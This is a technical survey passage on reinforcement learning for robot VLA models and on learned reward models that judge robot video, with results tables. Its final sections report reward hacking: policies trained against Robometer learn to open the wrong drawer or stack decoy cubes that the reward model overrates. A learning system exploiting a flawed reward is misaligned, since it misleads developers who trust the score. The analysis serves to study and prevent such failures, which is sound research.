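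Takeovers may also bias the value model. RECAP can keep the whole attempt, including the part the robot controlled. If the operator turns a failing attempt into a success, the value model could learn that the situation before the takeover usually ends well. The mistake that caused that situation would then look less serious than it was.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on robots with two arms and three cameras. They measured success rate and throughput (successes per hour), which also depends on speed.

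| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 unassisted in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 unassisted, 287 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 s | 600 unassisted and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled in the second round, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
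| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 unassisted, 429 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled, success above 90% |

The baseline is the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. On the shirt and espresso tasks, the failure rate fell by about half or more. On the box task, throughput dropped in the first round before it rose, and most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

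Physical Intelligence announced that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with failures roughly halving. A success rate that doubled to above 90 per cent would have started at about 45 per cent, so failures would have fallen more than fivefold.

Another experiment was designed to remove a specific fault. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed to do so. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Both versions of the paper say that the robot learned this entirely from unassisted attempts, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The result is therefore weaker evidence for learning without takeovers than the text suggests.

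The team tested each policy where it had collected the data, so the success rates show how much a robot can improve at a familiar workstation, not how well it would do in another café or factory. The company also ran longer demonstrations, including 13 hours of espresso making and more than two hours of folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. The laundry run is encouraging evidence that the skills can work in new settings, but no success rate was reported for it.

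### Other ways to use the same data

For the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with two other methods. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates recorded movements but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage, so poor movements have little influence. It reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower policies. A version of PPO that used denoising error in place of the missing probabilities was stable only with very small updates and did not perform well. RECAP had far higher throughput than both.

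The data came from running RECAP, which should have helped AWR and PPO. But PPO normally collects new attempts after every few updates, and here it had to learn from a fixed dataset, so the test provides little evidence about how PPO would perform in a fast simulator. AWR and PPO also started from a model whose early training did not include RECAP's advantage labels, so the difference in results does not come only from the final stage of training.

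Amin and colleagues also trained a policy on demonstrations and corrections alone, leaving out the unassisted attempts. It did worse than the full method on T-shirts and shorts. They report elsewhere in the paper that their two rounds on this task used no corrections, so it is unclear how many this policy had to learn from. In general, they found that the relative value of corrections and unassisted attempts depends on the task, and that using both usually works best.

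*Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a 2026 robot challenge, combined AWR with RECAP-style labels and found the labels very effective at making first attempts cleaner. They helped less with recovery from a ruined fold, because the robot's attempts contained few good examples of recovery. To provide such examples, *RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately makes objects slip or moves them, then records how to correct the resulting problems. Its comparison with RECAP used an outside reproduction because no official code was available, and the paper reports that neither method is clearly better.

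Standard RECAP's labels can be wrong because the value model labels the same attempts it was trained on, so it can overfit. If the model has memorised that an attempt failed, it may predict a low value from the first frame. The value then cannot fall much when the mistake happens, so the label understates the mistake. *SimPT* (2026) developed refined labels in simulation, partly by smoothing short fluctuations in the predictions. The gain across seven simulated tasks was small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points. On a real robot plugging in a network cable, the refined labels raised the number of successes from 18 to 24 out of 25.

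RECAP also works with other models. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applied it to GR00T, a VLA with separate parts for perception and control, without changing the model's design.

### What a round costs

One round on the boxes took 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or as much as 160 hours of robot time, not counting the time people spent flattening boxes and refilling stacks. The 300 attempts in a round on T-shirts took at most 17 hours of robot time, spread over four robots. Training used relatively little compute, averaging about 200 GPU-hours a round, with a range from 20 to 520.

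In every round, people still label the outcomes, reset the scene and take over when the robot gets stuck. Amin and colleagues list this dependence on people first among RECAP's limitations.

Each policy in the table also handles only one kind of task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reduces this problem by training one general model on data that includes the experience from RECAP. Its prompts describe the speed and quality of each recorded attempt, much as RECAP's labels do. By the company's measurements, the general model matches the specialized RECAP policies on the laundry, espresso and box tasks, and sometimes works faster.

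### EXPO-FT: learning during the attempts

RECAP collects a batch of attempts, then stops to retrain the whole model. Reinforcement learning can also run while the robot is working, so that each attempt benefits from the one before. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) did this with π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence.

The difference lies in what the system learns to predict. RECAP's value model rates a situation, so it can judge a movement only after the robot has made it. EXPO-FT trains a critic $Q(o,a)$ that rates a proposed movement $a$ in situation $o$ beforehand. At each decision:

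1. The VLA proposes eight short sequences of movements.
2. A small second network makes a slight change to each one, which gives 16 candidates.
3. The robot carries out the candidate with the highest rating from the critic.

The critic learns from the result. Its target for a movement is

$$r+\gamma\,Q(o',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $o'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the best candidate there, and $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. The reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The ratings spread backwards from success in this way, from the last movement to the one before it and so on. The second network trains to make changes that the critic rates highly, and the VLA continues to train by imitation.

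For each task, the team first collected 10 to 40 demonstrations and fine-tuned the VLA until it succeeded at least about 40 per cent of the time. An operator could take over during training. The table gives successes out of 30.

| Task | Robot data | After demonstrations | HG-DAgger | EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a toy egg | 18 min | 16 | 18 | 30 |
| Put a flower in a bottle | 14 min | 14 | 24 | 30 |
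| Scoop sweets | 20 min | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| Pocket a pool ball | 18 min | 23 | 14 | 30 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 19 min | 20.5 | 22.1 | 30 |

HG-DAgger made the robot worse at pool. Corrections show it roughly how to hit the ball, but a shot depends on exact speed, and imitation training doesn't account for whether the ball went in.

A perfect score in 30 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of about 90 per cent on any one task. The 19 minutes include only the robot's movements during training, not the demonstrations, resets or computation. The tasks are also much shorter than RECAP's. Dong and colleagues divided hanging a string of lights into three tasks and scored each separately.

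In tests on picking up a cube and flipping the egg, EXPO-FT also reached 30 out of 30 without any takeovers, though it needed more robot time. Unlike laundry, these tasks let a simple program recognise success, because the light comes on or the camera image shows the yolk's colour move to the other side. Each task needed its own rules, which judged more than 95 per cent of attempts correctly.

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a similar method from Physical Intelligence, leaves the VLA frozen and compresses its internal representation into one small vector. A small policy and critic use that vector to adjust the movements the VLA proposes. After minutes to hours of practice, with a person still labelling each attempt, the robot did the hardest part of some tasks up to three times faster, and its success rate at inserting a screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent.

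### Ninety-six robots and no new corrections

Takeovers become a bottleneck when many robots learn at once, because each operator can watch only a few. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested this on five tasks with two-armed robots, including putting a phone and its accessories in a box. HG-DAgger raised the average success of policies that started from π0 from 36.3 to 81.0 per cent, but adding robots eventually stopped helping on two tasks and lowered success on a third. Operators' limited attention is one possible reason.

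From that point, the robots learned without new corrections. The policy imitated only successful attempts. When an attempt failed, the software took about three seconds of video from just before the end, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and used those moments and the movements around them more often in training. For example, if a robot failed to fit the charger into its slot, the policy would train more on recordings of another robot fitting it successfully.

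This raised average success to 97.3 per cent, in 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. On phone packing, training with 96 robots raised success from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. The same paper's version of RECAP reached 75.0 per cent on that task, slightly below the starting policy, but it went through only one round.

Successful attempts were not enough by themselves. With 16 robots, the success rate was 64.2 per cent when successful attempts were chosen at random, well below the starting point, and 86.7 per cent when the method searched for similar moments. With eight robots, even the full method made the policy worse at packing phones. The researchers suggest that small fleets' successes are not varied enough to match the failures.

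One training run with 96 robots lasted almost seven hours, excluding the lunch break, for a total of about 660 hours of robot time. Operators gave no demonstrations or corrections, but they still had to watch for danger, judge every attempt and put the phones, chargers and boxes back.

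## General reward models that judge robot video: RoboReward and Robometer

RECAP and the fleet of 96 robots depend on people to judge every attempt, and EXPO-FT needs new success rules for each task. A general reward model is meant to remove this work. It is a single VLM that scores an attempt from a video and the instruction, ideally even for tasks and robots that were not in its training data.

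### A cup placed and then knocked over

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a saucer. After eight seconds the cup stands on the saucer. Then the arm hits it while pulling back, and at 12 seconds the cup lies on the table. A reward model could answer several questions about this video:

| Question | Answer at 8 seconds | Answer at 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task done? | Yes | No |
| How far along is it, from 0 to 1? | 1 | Perhaps 0.2 |
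| Did the last few seconds help? | Yes | No, they undid the work |
| Is this better than an attempt that ended with the cup still in the gripper? | Yes | Probably not |
| How much time remains? | None | Ten seconds, or no answer if the cup broke |

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers use similar names for models that measure different things. Confusing them can train the wrong behaviour. If the software ends the attempt at the first "done", it records a success at eight seconds and misses the fall. If it gives the progress score as a reward at every check, the robot can collect more reward by hovering near the saucer than by finishing the task.

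Rewarding changes in progress avoids both problems, because the loss from knocking the cup over cancels the gain from placing it, but small errors can add up over a long attempt. A comparison can rank two failures without showing that both failed. The time remaining depends on the robot's speed as well as the state of the task.

As with the closed fridge in the banana task, a single picture may not be enough to answer any of these questions.

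### RoboReward: one grade per attempt

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models to grade progress once, at the end of an attempt. The grade depends on the final state:

1. Nothing relevant to the task has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change.
3. There is good progress, but a major requirement or several smaller ones are unmet.
4. One minor requirement is unmet.
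5. Every requirement is met.

The overturned cup would get a low grade, however neatly the robot had placed it.

The team chose this scale after tests in simulation. Robots learned much faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score, and people can apply them more consistently. More accurate reward models also led to more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83.

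Most of the training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Lee and colleagues treated all of these demonstrations as successes, so they had to create failures from them in two ways:

- **Changing the instruction.** A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is only a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini describes each video and plans such alternatives, a small Qwen model writes them, and GPT-5 mini checks the grades.
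- **Cutting the video short.** The clip ends before the robot has finished.

The first method keeps the video and changes the text, so the model cannot grade a video by its appearance alone. For image questions, mDPO instead keeps the answer and changes the picture.

Neither method can produce footage of a failure, such as a cup falling over, that isn't in the original video. Natural failures come from a second source, RoboArena, in which people had scored robots' attempts at a wide range of tasks. Together, the two sources gave 45,072 training examples, which the team used to fine-tune Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

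### How much the artificial failures help

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 human-checked examples whose task descriptions did not appear in training. The table gives the average distance from the correct grade, so lower is better.

| Model | All sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
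| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| RoboReward 4B, trained without artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

RoboReward 8B came first, with an average error of about two-thirds of a grade. GPT-5 mini was close behind, but it had helped create and check the test labels. On RoboArena, where the grades come from people's scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the Qwen model that RoboReward started from.

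Artificial failures greatly reduced the 4B model's overall error but made almost no difference on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one type of robot, are too narrow to prepare a model for other robots. But outside RoboArena, the benchmark's failures were produced by the same two methods as those in the training data, so the model may also have improved because it had practised on similar examples. The benchmark alone therefore cannot show how well RoboReward recognises real failures on other robots.

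### Training real robots on the grades

A better test is whether a robot learns from the grades. The team used a small WidowX arm and DSRL, a reinforcement learning method that leaves a diffusion policy unchanged and learns which starting noise leads to good movements. Each training run lasted 6,000 time steps, with at most 70 per attempt. The success rates come from 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
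|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced about two-thirds of the improvement that human labels did on the first task and seven-eighths on the second. The gap on the drawer task was only two successes in 20. Both tasks were new to RoboReward, but its training data included thousands of examples from the same type of robot arm.

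Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained for reasoning about robots, including estimating their progress. In one attempt to open a drawer, the gripper failed to grasp the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and dragged the box. It also gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one that ended with a monkey apparently still hanging above a towel.

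These are hallucinations like those in image descriptions, but they affect the reward. A false score of 5 makes the robot more likely to miss the handle in the same way again. LLaVA-RLHF addresses the problem by giving the reward model human captions, but a robot's new attempt has none. Judges of image answers can often compare an answer with a reference text, as Qwen's judge does, but a robot judge has to work out what happened from the video.

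Separate benchmarks, including VLRewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, test models that judge answers about images. Lee and colleagues believe VLMs are much worse at rewarding robots than at judging images or text, but they tested only the robot case.

### Robometer: adding comparisons between attempts

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to answer three of the questions about the cup. The model estimates progress and success after each frame of a video, and predicts which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better. It builds on Qwen3-VL 4B, and its training data contains more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot.

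For successful demonstrations, the progress label is just the share of the video that has passed. Most failures have no such label, because it is hard to give a number to the progress of a robot that fumbles and tries again. But a success is clearly better than a failure at the same task, so comparisons allow the model to learn from unlabelled failures. The training pairs come from three sources:

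- **Different results on the same task:** the more successful attempt wins.
- **Different tasks:** the video that matches the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress label of zero.
- **Rewound video:** a normal recording beats a copy that runs partly backwards. The progress labels fall during the reversed part.

When Robometer rewards a robot, it normally receives one video and the comparison output plays no part. Comparisons help only by changing the network that all three outputs share. Liang and colleagues measured the effect on 976 recordings from scenes that were absent from the training data:

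| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Agreement with the true ranking of attempts | Score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking figure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, 0.31 means 66 per cent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82 per cent. The first column hardly changes, so a test on successful videos alone would not have shown the improvement. A model can do well on such a test by giving later frames higher scores.

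In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's progress estimate rises during the approach and falls sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stays high. Rewound videos alone might not teach a model to recognise such a failure, because a reversed video of a cup being placed shows the gripper carrying the cup away, not the cup tipping over. Recordings of real failures can provide these missing examples.

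### From better rankings to better robots

Robometer also led to better results on a real arm. The team started from π0 and trained it with DSRL. The reward model determined when each attempt was finished, so people only had to reset the scene.

| Task | Starting policy | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, and the one-stage training took at most 45 minutes. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. In the two-stage task, the reward model also controlled when the second stage began, so it could start that stage too soon, like RoboStep's checker.

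The comparison favours Robometer because RoboReward's developers trained it to grade finished attempts, and here it also had to give feedback during them. But even when Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its ranking score was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B, so its larger dataset is not its only advantage.

Robometer's progress labels still assume that demonstrations advance at a constant rate, so a pause counts as progress. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such labels make reward models overestimate the progress of robots that stall or fail. Its model instead compares the current image with images from one successful demonstration, each with a progress value that the user can set. For example, the user can count touching a drawer handle as 20 or 60 per cent of the task.

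Yuheng was trained on about 16,000 recordings, labeled by what had been achieved rather than how much time had passed. On its developers' own benchmark, its 4-billion-parameter version beat Robometer, which uses the same base model, and a 27-billion-parameter version beat GPT-6 Astra. These scores measure agreement with labels, not how well robots learn from the reward.

### VLAC: rewarding changes in progress

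Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier trained a model called VLAC to compare two images from an attempt. It predicts how much closer the second is to the goal, with a negative number for a step backwards. For frames $i$ and $i+\Delta t$ of a successful recording with $T$ frames, the training label is

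$$c=\frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

The label is the share of the remaining time that passes between the two frames. Swapping the order of the frames produces negative examples, and a mismatched instruction gives a label of zero.

To get total progress $v$ from these changes when testing the model, Zhai and colleagues use

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+c\,(1-v)$$

If progress is 0.6 and the robot completes half of what remains, the new value is 0.8. But once $v$ reaches 1, the second term is always zero, so knocking over the finished cup would leave the total at 1. Robot training uses each change as a reward rather than relying on this total, and a separate check decides whether the task is done.

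On four real tasks, including scooping rice and unfolding a mat, PPO training with VLAC's rewards raised success from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts. The policy had first learned from nearly 100 demonstrations. Final success rates ranged from 80 to 100 per cent, with ten trials per task. The main comparison is with versions that added human help rather than with a reward for final success alone, so it doesn't show how much the progress signal contributed.

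VLAC did poorly in Liang and colleagues' ranking test, scoring 0.08. They gave it no reference demonstration of the task, although Zhai and colleagues had found that one usually makes VLAC's estimates much more accurate.

### VLP: preferences that depend on the instruction

*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that labels preference pairs and is itself trained without human labels. It learns three rules for comparing two videos. If both show the instructed task, it ranks the more successful one higher. If neither does, it ranks them equally. If only one does, it ranks that one higher, even when the robot in it moves at random and the robot in the other video does a different task perfectly.

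Under the last rule, VLP could often pick the winner by recognising the objects without judging the robot's movements, because it learned from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks with different objects.

The team trained VLP on 45 tasks and used it to label 100 pairs for each of five others. Robots that learned from these labels succeeded 71.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62.9 per cent for robots that learned from labels calculated from the simulator's reward. With two other learning methods, the gains were 2.3 and 5.8 percentage points.

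These gains are surprising because the two sets of labels agreed 97.4 per cent of the time. On the button-pressing task, about seven labels in 100 differed, yet success rose from 72.6 to 90.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulator's reward describes some tasks poorly. Because so few labels differed, chance may also have contributed.

### Letting people name what they are judging

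The models so far reduce quality to a single score or choice, but people may reasonably disagree about which of two attempts is better. For example, one robot may put toast on a plate with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators name their own criteria, such as speed or careful handling, and choose a winner on each. A reward model $r(\tau\mid c)$ then scores attempt $\tau$ on criterion $c$. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the criteria:

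$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_c\log\sigma\big(r(\tau_w^c\mid c)-r(\tau_l^c\mid c)\big)$$

where $\tau_w^c$ is the attempt that won on criterion $c$ and $\tau_l^c$ the one that lost. The same attempt can win on speed and lose on care. The policy then trains by imitation with all the criteria and scores as part of its input. In use, the operator asks for high scores, much as RECAP sets its label to "positive".

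Across four real tasks with 20 attempts each, this method scored 38 percentage points higher than the next-best method. Robots that learned only from success or failure put plates in the right place but often dropped them.

The advantage was much smaller on a simulated task of putting two objects into containers. Keeping the criteria separate gave a success rate of 84 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a single overall preference with the same number of comparisons, and the difference was within the margin of error. A second simulation gave stronger evidence for separate criteria. The policy learned to place a part quickly on a right peg, although the demonstrations showed fast placement only on a left peg and slow placement on the right.

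This approach requires much of the human labeling that general reward models are meant to avoid. For the toast task alone, annotators compared 295 pairs of attempts and made 1,477 judgments under 41 labels. Each judgment took less time than a single overall preference, because annotators made about five judgments per viewing. The criteria also changed as the robot improved. In the shorts-folding task, the annotator first judged whether each fold happened, and later looked for wrinkles and uneven edges.

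## How robot reward models fail when tested and optimised against

In most robot recordings, the task gets closer to completion as time passes and the arm moves towards the object. A reward model can therefore score these recordings accurately by using only signs of progress such as elapsed time and arm movement. This weakness shows only when the signs don't match real progress, for example when a robot makes all the movements of wiping a table with nothing in its gripper.

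### Four misleading situations

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, collected such cases in a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K. Its 1,117 videos show five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras recording each attempt. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that policies really make. The benchmark tests four situations in particular:

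| Situation | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot goes through the motion of watering a plant, but the plant gets no water | A lower score than for an attempt that waters the plant |
| Wrong object or destination | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | A lower score than for the right basket |
| A result later lost | The robot puts books on a shelf, then knocks the shelf over | A falling score when the shelf falls |
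| Decisive view missing | The wrist camera faces the front of a drawer while the robot puts a bottle opener inside | A report that the view is insufficient |

Annotators labelled the videos by first writing down what each instruction requires and whether each result has to last. A book must stay on the shelf, but a robot that rings a bell keeps its credit after moving away. They then marked when the robot met a requirement, failed at one or undid earlier work, and a program turned these marks into a score over time. In the bookshelf video, the score drops to zero when the shelf falls after 19.6 seconds, whereas a score based only on completed actions would still end at 0.25.

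The program also gives temporary credit while the robot is attempting a step, and withdraws it if the step fails.

### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Developers often test reward models with value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how consistently a model's scores rise over the course of a successful video. Robometer's versions performed nearly the same on this kind of test.

Suppose a robot has to put two cups on saucers. It places one, knocks it off, puts it back and then places the other. The table compares a perfect evaluator with a clock that measures only how much of the video has passed.

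| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | VOC | F1 for lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect evaluator | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

VOC compares an evaluator's scores with time, so the clock gets a perfect VOC because its score is the time. The perfect evaluator gets a lower VOC because its score drops when the cup falls.

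The last column measures how well an evaluator detects falls in the label, which VOC misses. RRM-Bench-1K compares scores one second apart and checks whether they fall when the label falls. F1, also used in DocR1's page reward, is lower when the evaluator misses real falls or reports false ones. A clock's score never falls, so its F1 is 0.

### Good at ranking attempts, poor at noticing setbacks

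Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on the benchmark: 19 reward models built for robots, seven general VLMs, and one model that assigns probabilities to fixed answers. The table shows some single-camera results, with the clock for comparison. Flora-Rewarder is a robot reward model with 27 billion parameters.

| Evaluator | VOC | F1 for lost progress | Completed attempts in its top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
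| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 47% (chance) |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.252 | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 87% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.832 | 0.214 | 100% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.072 | 93% |
| VLAC 8B | 0.414 | 0.169 | 40% |

The last column shows how well each evaluator filters attempts. The researchers ranked the attempts by final score, kept the top tenth and counted how many of those had completed the task. With the best evaluators, the top tenth contained about twice as many successes as a random tenth would. Judging by the percentages, the top tenth was probably only about 30 attempts, so the differences between the best four evaluators may be due to chance.

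Detecting setbacks was much harder. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 of any evaluator, 0.366. It detected about a quarter of the setbacks, and about three-quarters of those it reported were real. RoboReward, which was built to grade finished attempts, detected only 4 per cent, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

The labels make the task look somewhat harder than it is. About half of the 1,702 falls occur when the program withdraws temporary credit after a failed step. An evaluator that gives no credit until the cup is on the saucer would miss both the temporary rise and the fall, even though scoring this way is reasonable. Only 66 falls, all from seven attempts, occur because an earlier result was lost. Robometer detected 55 per cent of these and RoboReward detected none.

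Wrong destinations were a clearer weakness. When the general VLMs scored a whole video, they detected 12 to 39 per cent of the falls that followed a dropped object or failed release, but at most 6 per cent of those that followed a placement in the wrong spot. Unlike a dropped object, a product in the wrong basket looks like success unless the model checks the basket against the instruction.

Reward models differed widely in the final scores they gave to the same kind of mistake. The researchers took 34 failed attempts in which the robot moved ineffectively or broke the instruction, and counted how many scored at least as high as a typical completed attempt at the same task. The share was 3 per cent with Flora-Rewarder, 9 per cent with Robometer and 72 per cent with VLAC 8B.

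When the camera missed important evidence, 24 of 26 evaluators became less accurate, and none could indicate that the view was insufficient. Twenty-two videos showed nothing relevant to the task. When comparing pairs of frames from these videos, six of the seven general VLMs chose "progress" 55 to 99 per cent of the time. The prompt allowed only "progress" or "regress", so this result does not show whether they could have recognised the problem. When they scored the whole video, their scores hardly changed. That is reasonable when nothing relevant is visible, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the task was advancing out of view.

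### More successes and more wrong drawers

Benchmark videos are fixed, but in reinforcement learning the policy changes in response to the reward model's scores, so it can learn to produce attempts that the model misjudges.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained a diffusion policy with PPO, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward and keeping Robometer unchanged. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

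| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

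In simulation, training with the Robometer reward model raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on true task completion raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures, so the extra failures came from the reward model, not from the task or the training algorithm.

A developer could easily miss this, because success went up and Robometer had seemed accurate before training. At that point, a random success had an 85 per cent chance of scoring higher than a random failure. But 83 per cent of the failures were easy to recognise because they achieved little. Against failures that opened the wrong drawer, a success had only a 54 per cent chance of scoring higher. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had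 opened the middle one.

The formula behind DPO explains why both outcomes became more common. It multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong drawers. Its overall average was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt had the average score of its group and $\beta$ were 0.5, the shares would change as follows:

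| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Multiplied by | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 1.4 | 47% |

Training produced something close to this. An outcome becomes more common when it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if successes score higher.

Training can also make a policy succeed less often. In a more restricted experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise, and some of the highest-scoring patterns led to the wrong drawer. In one run with GRPO, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

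### A check before training

Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict results. In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks mainly replaced correct ones. In one arrangement, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent, as predicted. In two other arrangements, where the prediction was no increase, wrong stacks fell to zero. Across the drawer and stacking tasks, the explanation was right in all nine cases, seven of which were predicted before training.

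A developer can apply the rule by running the starting policy once, labelling the outcomes and comparing their average scores. This took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The check covers only failures that someone thought to label, so it would miss unexpected kinds of shortcut.

When the check predicts a problem, the reward has to change, because gentler training only slows the growth of wrong-drawer failures. The last row of the drawer table shows one fix. After each simulated attempt, the software returns every object not named in the instruction to its original place, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. In these images, an attempt that opened only the upper drawer appears to have achieved nothing. On the stacking task, the same fix raised success from 19 to 82 per cent and eliminated wrong stacks.

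Re-rendering needs a simulator during training, although the policies kept the benefit on the real arm. It also erases side effects from the images. If the robot opens the right drawer but knocks over a vase on the way, the new images show the vase upright, and the robot receives full reward.

### Why filtering needs less accuracy than training

Robometer did best as a filter in RRM-Bench-1K, but a robot trained with it as the reward learned to open the wrong drawer. These results are compatible because a filter only has to put good attempts at the top of a fixed list, while a training reward affects attempts throughout the list.

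Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to one attempt that succeeds, 0.7 to one that opens the wrong drawer, and 0.1 to each of eight that achieve nothing. A filter that keeps only the best attempt keeps the success. GRPO instead subtracts the average score of 0.24 from each score and divides by the standard deviation of 0.28, so the success gets an advantage of +2.3 and the wrong drawer gets +1.6. The policy then opens the wrong drawer more often, which gives GRPO more of these attempts to reinforce in the next round.

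A filter also doesn't need an accurate score for every moment. RoboReward missed almost every setback in RRM-Bench-1K but could still recognise a finished task. When a developer rewards a robot for each change in progress, a reward model that misses setbacks doesn't penalise the robot for undoing a step.

Filtering still fails when the attempts include many convincing failures. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts from another version of the drawer experiment, including some by policies trained with Robometer. Of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores, 13 had opened the wrong drawer. Training a new policy to imitate the filtered attempts and then filtering its attempts would also optimise against the reward, so repeated filtering may be unsafe even if filtering once is safe.

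### The right result in the wrong way

A robot can also finish a task in a way that people would reject. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, ICML, 2026) describes a video of a robot told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but the scores from all three reward models tested keep rising. In another video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate, and the scores from two of the models keep rising.

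The models' scores were compared with people's scores for real attempts in RoboArena, which also supplied RoboReward's natural failures. On picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people about which attempt was better in 72 to 77 per cent of pairs. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they agreed in only 52 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

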